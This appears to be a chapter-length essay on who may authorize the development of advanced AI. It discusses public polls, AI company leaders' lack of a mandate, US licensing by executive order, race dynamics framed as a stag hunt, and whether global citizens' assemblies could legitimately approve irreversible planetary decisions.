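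Even so, the results consistently show that most Americans want AI developers to work more slowly and under binding rules, and that relatively few want to stop them altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. However, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and 39 per cent of the AP-NORC respondents trusted neither party to handle it well. In the Future of Life Institute poll, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind. Many people who want more caution would apparently be content to let experts impose it.

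A poll cannot authorize anything, because its respondents have no right to decide for anyone else and are not responsible for the consequences. They may also spend only a few seconds on a question they have never considered. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) therefore goes too far in finding a "clear mandate" for caution. But polls can undermine a claim to have permission. When almost two-thirds of people think a company is moving too fast, it is hard for the company to argue that they have tacitly accepted its plans by using its products.

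### Nobody elected the developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that he has no democratic mandate. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with decisions about AI being made "by a few companies, by a few people". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said this was one reason he had always supported regulation.

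In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that regulation starts too late. He thinks a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build AI that can replace people at work, but companies instead ask the public how to adjust a technology they have already decided to build. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) makes the broader charge that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

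Lovely is right about the order of the questions, since a person who can only comment on details has no way to refuse. But the polls don't establish his claim that no public would vote to build such AI. Most respondents preferred safety standards to a ban, though they might have answered differently if the question had mentioned their jobs. Torres's demand for consent, taken literally, would give each person a veto, but a decision by a body entitled to make it would answer much of the complaint.

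In September 2026, an interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", then qualified this as oversight or joint governance, which would be "the work of years". He worries, reasonably, that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. But Lovely notes that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both predictions are right, joint governance will come after the decisions it is meant to govern.

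### The case for going ahead without a vote

Nobody voted on electricity, the car or the internet. In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) likewise defends the fact that nobody elected Amodei. Requiring a vote on every invention would have prevented many good ones. But people adopted cars gradually, and legislatures introduced driving licences, speed limits and seat belt requirements as the dangers became clear. The precedent therefore supports letting companies deploy models that a government can still withdraw. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for a technology that might leave no chance to correct mistakes. Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian commission with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 rather than leave it to private companies. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments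 have a say in their use.

It is also hard to find a moment at which to hold the vote. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and no single release turns ordinary AI into transformative AI. But laws often draw lines through gradual changes, as they do with drivers' blood alcohol. The gradual approach also hides how risks accumulate. If each of 20 successive models had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

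1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

A voter might accept any one of those models and still reject a combined risk of 18 per cent. Legislatures therefore have reason to set conditions for a series of models, and to require separate permission for acts that are easier to identify, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous system. Handing over authority is harder to identify, because officials can come to rely on AI advice long before anyone formally gives up a power.

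The most common objection in Washington to slowing AI development is that rivals would continue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, replies in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the race resembles a "stag hunt". In this game, each hunter would prefer to help catch a stag but settles for a hare if the others seem likely to leave.

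Suppose that a country values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If q is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so the country should slow down when q is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised its confidence that the rival would slow down from 50 to 80 per cent would change its choice. But if winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so more trust would not change the choice. Landemore and Tang assume that leaders would rather share a safe slowdown than win a dangerous race. This may be true of leaders who take the risk of extinction seriously, but not of those who mainly see AI as a weapon.

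In either case, the existence of rivals affects which choice is wise but does not determine who should make it. Congress could find the argument convincing and vote to continue, which would give the developers a mandate, at least from Americans.

Delay might also cost lives. Amodei hopes that AI could help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports. Suppose that transformative AI would save 10 million lives a year, and that delaying it for a year would reduce the chance of it killing everyone by Δ. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

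Δ × 8 billion > 10 million, or Δ > 0.125 per cent.

That is a low threshold, even without counting later generations. But a delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. A delay could also do much less harm if narrower AI tools can produce many of the same cures, as several signatories of the superintelligence statement say.

Patients are also members of the public and can weigh the medical benefits of AI for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. Yet 57 per cent thought that nobody should develop such AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable.

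Amodei has stated a principle that weakens both arguments. In November 2026, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in certain circumstances hand over decisions to superintelligent AI, he called government by AI a "terrible idea". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes him as saying that legitimacy should never be sacrificed for "efficiency or security". If that is right, faster cures and a lead over China can be used to seek the public's permission, but they don't justify going ahead without it.

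### What stands in for a mandate

For most decisions, companies rely on their own safety policies. They define thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and promise further precautions when a model reaches one. Under this kind of expert caution, the people who know the models best set the thresholds, but a company under commercial pressure decides both where each threshold is and whether a model has crossed it.

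The US government began to intervene with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. Ten days later, the government issued its order against Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organizations. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

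Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this when the president signed the order. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers.

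An elected president has a better claim than a company to make such decisions for Americans. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models also needed less justification than an irreversible act would, because it was a halt rather than a release and lasted less than three weeks. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes an approach based on broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Neither voters nor the companies that have to follow a rule can judge it if they are not allowed to read it.

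Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting with over military uses of Claude. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. If officials had published their criteria and evidence, the company could have shown whether the government was applying the same standard to everyone.

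In September 2026, several company leaders themselves called for restraint. Amodei described the speed of progress as a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. On 12 September he called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already urged the US government to support an international slowdown.

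The biologists who warned against mirror life dropped their own projects, but the AI companies kept building. The companies' leaders can reply that mirror cells had little commercial value and that no rival was close to making one. Outside evaluators would still make a real difference, because they could detect a company that broke its word. But they would judge each company against thresholds it had set for itself, as Landemore and Tang observe. The employees' appeal comes closer to seeking a mandate, since they asked a government to act instead of deciding the matter among themselves.

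### How much power the public has

The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare these arrangements. It measures how much power over a decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Existing arrangements |
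|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Companies' thresholds, the September promises |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which decides | Anthropic's public consultation on Claude's principles |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance | |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met | |
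| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes are used | |

The 2023 consultation asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for Claude. Anthropic used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Lovely dismisses such exercises as little more than market research. That is harsh, since the participants did influence a product, but Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored every answer.

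The American framework is harder to place because voters elected the president, and elections count as democratic processes. But the decisions about whether Anthropic should withdraw its models and what the secret criteria should be belong at level 0, because neither was made through a democratic process. If Congress set public criteria that officials had to apply, the criteria would be at level 3.

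A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a company at level 2 for releasing models and level 4 for the rules its models follow. Such a company could let the public write every rule for its chatbot's behavior and still decide alone whether to automate its research. A high level also does not guarantee a good decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a process can be risky if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative.

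The required level should probably rise as a decision becomes harder to reverse. Level 1 may be enough for a chatbot's manners, which a company can quickly change. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model needs at least level 2, and the company should be able to veto a "yes" but not a "no". It could still publish later if it vetoed a "yes", while vetoing a "no" would defeat the purpose of asking.

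Automating AI research is a good candidate for level 4, because there may be no time to organise a vote once the research speeds up. A law could require a public decision when outside evaluators find that AI is doing a set share of a company's research, and forbid the company to go further without permission. Handing over authority that people might never recover also needs a binding decision, and arguably a larger majority than usual.

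Ovadya and colleagues require every process to have a "constituent population", the people whose representatives take part, but their levels do not specify who those people should be. If Congress voted on whether Anthropic could automate its research, the decision would be at level 3, even though about 96 per cent of the world's people had no part in it.

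## Could a global citizens' assembly authorize planetary decisions?

A global citizens' assembly could include people whom a vote in Congress leaves out. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by stratified lottery, in which organizers draw names at random and balance the group to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A hundred people can spend an afternoon questioning an expert, which a worldwide electorate could not do.

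National citizens' assemblies have sometimes anticipated what voters would decide. In 2017, 64 per cent of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In France, a convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government and parliament weakened others. In Ireland, voters and parliament authorized abortion after the assembly had voted, but no world electorate exists to authorize what a global assembly proposes.

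### How to build one

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met online in 2021, was the first attempt to hold a citizens' assembly for the whole world. Its organizers came from civil society groups and research institutes. They had to solve seven problems, roughly in this order:

1. **Places.** A computer drew 100 points on the world map. Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that the lottery used NASA data on population density, so crowded regions received more points.
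2. **People.** Local organizations near each point looked for candidates, sometimes by approaching strangers in the street. The final group was meant to match humanity in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change.
3. **Translation.** English was the common language, and local hosts or translators interpreted for members who did not speak it.
4. **Evidence.** A committee of nine experts prepared an information booklet, and members watched recorded talks.
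5. **Facilitation.** Members did most of their work in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker.
6. **Decision rule.** Editors combined the groups' texts, and all the members then evaluated the result. This is a sensible way to write a declaration, but an assembly that gives permission also needs to settle in advance how many members must agree.
7. **Link to power.** The organizers presented the members' declaration at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. No government had agreed to follow it.

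### What happened in 2021

The Global Assembly's published session plans list 98 participants, not the intended 100. The participants met for 68 hours in 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December. More than 50 people supported the discussions, about one for every two members, which helps explain why such an assembly is expensive.

In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly through surveys, observation and 48 interviews. None of them helped design it, but Nicole Curato chaired one of its advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. They focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, and richer members may have had fewer difficulties than those interviewed.

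They found that selection was less random in some places than the map suggested. In a village where everyone knows everyone, a host can hardly pick a stranger, and in a high-crime city it may be unsafe to stop people in the street. The members still came from very different backgrounds, but they expressed a narrower range of views. Most called for fairer and faster action on climate change. Few challenged economic growth or doubted that climate change was real. The evidence may have persuaded the sceptics, or they may have kept quiet because the experts had already set the limits of the discussion.

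Members learned a great deal but deliberated less. Many described the assembly as a classroom, with facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates. Because the expert talks were recorded, members had little chance to challenge the speakers. Translation was uneven, and power cuts and poor internet connections repeatedly interrupted some members. Members were most engaged when they made songs or videos about their own lives.

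The assembly attracted attention and inspired some members to act, but Curato and colleagues describe how hard it was to influence the negotiations. The timing can't have helped, since COP26 ended five weeks before the assembly did. John Dryzek, a political theorist at the University of Canberra, replies in his foreword to the evaluation that people should compare the assembly with the real alternatives, which are haphazard UN consultations and a global civil society dominated by organizations from rich countries. That is a good defence of the assembly as a way to hear from people, but authorizing an irreversible decision requires more than improving on a haphazard consultation.

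### Genome editing and AI

Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global assembly on genome editing in the journal *Science* in 2020. After national discussions, at least 100 people from around the world, none with a professional or campaigning interest in the subject, would consider what principles should govern the technology. The main results so far seem to be national, including a citizens' jury in Australia in 2021 and one in Britain in 2022. The British jurors all had personal experience of genetic conditions, so they had more at stake than most people, but their views could not show what a cross-section of the public would think.

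Since then, interest has shifted towards AI. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include an organization called the Global Citizens' Assembly, aims to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

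Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to move faster. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes three stages. First, AI systems would question hundreds of millions of their users and draft a statement of what people want from AI. Smaller groups would then revise the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly convened by the UN.

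The first two stages have precedents. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and in 2022 Meta held online discussions with almost 6,500 people in 32 countries. But even a very large survey can be badly wrong. If an AI company questioned all of its billion users, it might find that 60 per cent approved of a plan, while only 40 per cent of the other seven billion people would. Support across the whole population would then be 42.5 per cent.

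Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected rather than discarded. This is a reasonable defence of a statement of principles, because people can amend it. The same argument would not justify an irreversible release, since the people left out could not correct the decision once they were included.

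### An assembly as a witness

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. They describe a race between companies within each country and another between the United States and China. American companies argue that binding rules would let China win, so ending the international race would also remove the excuse for the domestic one.

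Landemore and Tang see both races as stag hunts driven by distrust, so they think the players need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories could provide some of it by checking whether each laboratory was keeping to the agreed pace, but evaluators brought in by the laboratories would not reassure a rival government. The players also need a witness they all believe, which might be an assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both laboratories and governments.

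More players need more assurance. In the two-country example, a country should slow down only if the chance that its rival will is above two-thirds. If a company with the same payoffs has five rivals, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing, the chance that all five keep their word must be above two-thirds. If each independently does so with probability r, the condition is

r^5 > 2/3, or r > 0.92.

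A company that is 90 per cent sure of each rival should therefore keep racing.

Assurance that rivals had slowed down would not help with a leader who would rather win alone. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump's reply to that month's calls for a slowdown, "whoever wins AI, wins." If he means this, proof that China had slowed down might only encourage him to race.

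### Authority or credibility?

A witness who reports facts needs credibility rather than authority. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is slowing down, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports that it is. If the government trusts the witness, its estimate rises to 90 per cent, above the two-thirds it needs to stop racing. But suppose it thinks there is an even chance that China controls the witness, who would then report a slowdown whether or not there was one. Its estimate then rises only to 63 per cent, and it keeps racing.

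*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents because they are slow, lack specialized knowledge and might have to see dangerous information. They can, however, develop norms about safety and responsibility. Inspectors could therefore report what laboratories are doing, and the assembly could recommend how much risk is acceptable and what should trigger a pause. Two rival governments might both adopt its recommendation because neither had written it.

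A global citizens' assembly would need credibility in both Washington and Beijing, which may be difficult to establish. If its 100 members were chosen in proportion to national population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. American officials could call this biased, but giving each country the same number of seats would make the assembly less representative of humanity. Members from countries with repressive governments might also be afraid to displease them, since they would have to go home afterwards.

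An assembly's credibility would not be enough to stop a company that disagreed with it. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, argues that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules as well as each company's conscience. Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, under which manufacturers changed their refrigerants once they had a date for phasing out the old ones. Governments gave that treaty its force. An assembly could help governments agree on a similar date for AI, but could not impose one.

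An assembly needs more than credibility to authorize a planetary decision. If it approves handing power to AI systems that nobody can switch off, the people it endangers can ask what gave it the right.

### What a hundred people can show

One answer is that the assembly reached the conclusion that humanity would have reached with the same time and information. In a simple random sample of n people, if a proportion p of them supports a proposal, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

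1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a randomly selected assembly of 100 people, with support near one-half, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the assembly splits 55 to 45, worldwide support could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent. If only 48 per cent of the world would approve after deliberating, there is still a 31 per cent chance that a majority of the assembly would.

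A larger assembly would need a smaller majority to suggest that most of the world agreed. With about 400 members, 55 percent would be just enough, while an assembly of 100 would need about 60 percent. A supermajority rule therefore makes more sense in an assembly than in a referendum, because it allows for the chance that a different lottery would have produced a different majority.

A real assembly would be less accurate than these figures imply. Members influence one another, so their votes are not independent. If votes within discussion groups of five have a correlation of 0.2, the margin rises from 10 points to about 13. The formula also doesn't account for the bias from missing people who declined an invitation or whom a local host never found. Running more assemblies of the same kind would not correct that bias.

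The lottery also leaves out most small countries. A country of 10 million people has about a 12 per cent chance of having even one member among 100. If gene-drive mosquitoes were going to reach that country first, its people could fairly object that the assembly that approved the release included none of them. Curato and colleagues recommend guaranteeing places for people from the areas most affected by climate change. For other technologies, somebody would first have to decide which areas would be most affected.

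### Lafont's objection

Even if a global assembly were a perfect sample of humanity, billions of people would not have taken part. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting an assembly decide requires everyone else to defer to it blindly. After weeks of study, its members no longer think like the public they came from. Someone who disagrees with them has no particular reason to treat their conclusion as her own, and cannot vote them out. Lafont writes that "deference is blind if there is no such capacity for control". She prefers that citizens come to endorse laws through public debate open to all.

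In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) replies that full endorsement is impossible in any real society and that not all deference is blind. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because they judge that an orderly evacuation will save lives. People might likewise follow an assembly because they think its members resemble them and have studied the question more carefully.

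Goodin's example is a 1999 gathering of randomly chosen Australians, held before a referendum on becoming a republic. Many arrived opposed to letting parliament choose the president but supported it after discussion. Goodin thinks television viewers could reasonably have changed their minds too. But voters rejected the republic by about 55 to 45 percent. The participants may have reached the better conclusion, but they could not have authorized a republic on behalf of the voters who rejected it.

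Goodin says that his argument does not justify demanding deference from people who are unconvinced by it. It therefore supports an advisory assembly much more strongly than one that decides for people. A farmer who has never heard of the assembly has not judged whether to trust it. Irreversibility also strengthens Lafont's point about control, since people who came to distrust an assembly could not recall the mosquitoes it had approved.

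The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* suggests paying less attention to temporary assemblies and more to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. Parties, unions and campaign groups are often less representative than an assembly chosen by lottery, but unlike an assembly that has disbanded, they still exist to answer for a decision that goes wrong.

### Questions, money and refusals

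The experts who prepared the 2021 assembly's evidence also chose its question, which was how humanity could address the climate crisis "in a fair and effective way", according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. Members could propose almost anything in response, but they were not asked to approve a particular project. An assembly asked how to release a gene drive safely would have little opportunity to reject the release, so a request for authorization should name a specific action and allow a plain "no". Members should also be able to add questions and call their own witnesses.

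Funders can influence a global citizens' assembly. Global Assembly hoped to create a permanent body funded mostly by citizens' donations, with more than 10 million participants a year by 2030. Landemore's quicker plan would depend on AI companies' money and software. She warns that the models' outputs often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the countries surveyed, so their summaries could distort what people said. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

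The companies do not reach everyone either. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive excluded Chinese users because he believed the United States should not cooperate with China. A consultation through ChatGPT would therefore leave out China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and the government that most needs to trust the result. The companies could pay for an early consultation on what people want, but they should not finance or run an assembly meant to be independent of them.

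Governments can refuse to take part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a session to which the United States sent only working-level officials, although organizers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. A government could also stop local groups from recruiting assembly members. Filling the empty seats with people from elsewhere would keep the assembly at 100 members but leave that country's people without a say.

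Landemore does not expect the result of her process to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that ignored the result might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. Losing these could matter to a small country, but probably less to the United States, which controls much of the chip supply. A declaration can also take decades to gain influence, and a laboratory could take an irreversible step next year.

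### Four possible powers

An assembly need not have the final say to be useful:

| Power | What the assembly could do | What it would need | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a decision | A fair process and public attention | Governments ignore it |
| Agenda-setting | Put a proposal before bodies that must vote on it | A rule obliging those bodies to respond | Organizers control the question |
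| Veto | Delay or block an action | A law or treaty that binds those able to act | It blocks something that would have saved lives |
| Final decision | Permit an action on everyone's behalf | Authority over everyone exposed to it | A mistaken approval cannot be undone |

A global citizens' assembly could advise governments and set agendas now. If a treaty required governments to vote on the assembly's proposals and publish their reasons, ministers could still reject the proposals but could no longer ignore them, as they could in Glasgow.

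A veto is more ambitious but easier to justify than a power of final decision. As with strong radio messages, preventing an action requires fewer countries to agree than permitting it does. A treaty among the few countries able to cool the planet could therefore give an assembly the power to stop them from doing so, but not the power to approve the cooling on everyone else's behalf.

Such a treaty could require two successive assemblies, each chosen by a new lottery, to approve an action before governments voted on it. If 45 per cent of the world would support the action after deliberation, one assembly of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of approving it, and the chance that two in a row approve it is less than 2 per cent. If 55 per cent would support it, the chance that both approve is about 67 per cent. The rule would therefore delay some worthwhile projects, but a third assembly could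 reconsider them. For a treatment that would save lives immediately, the treaty should set a short deadline for convening the next assembly, so that organizers could not block the treatment indefinitely by failing to convene it.
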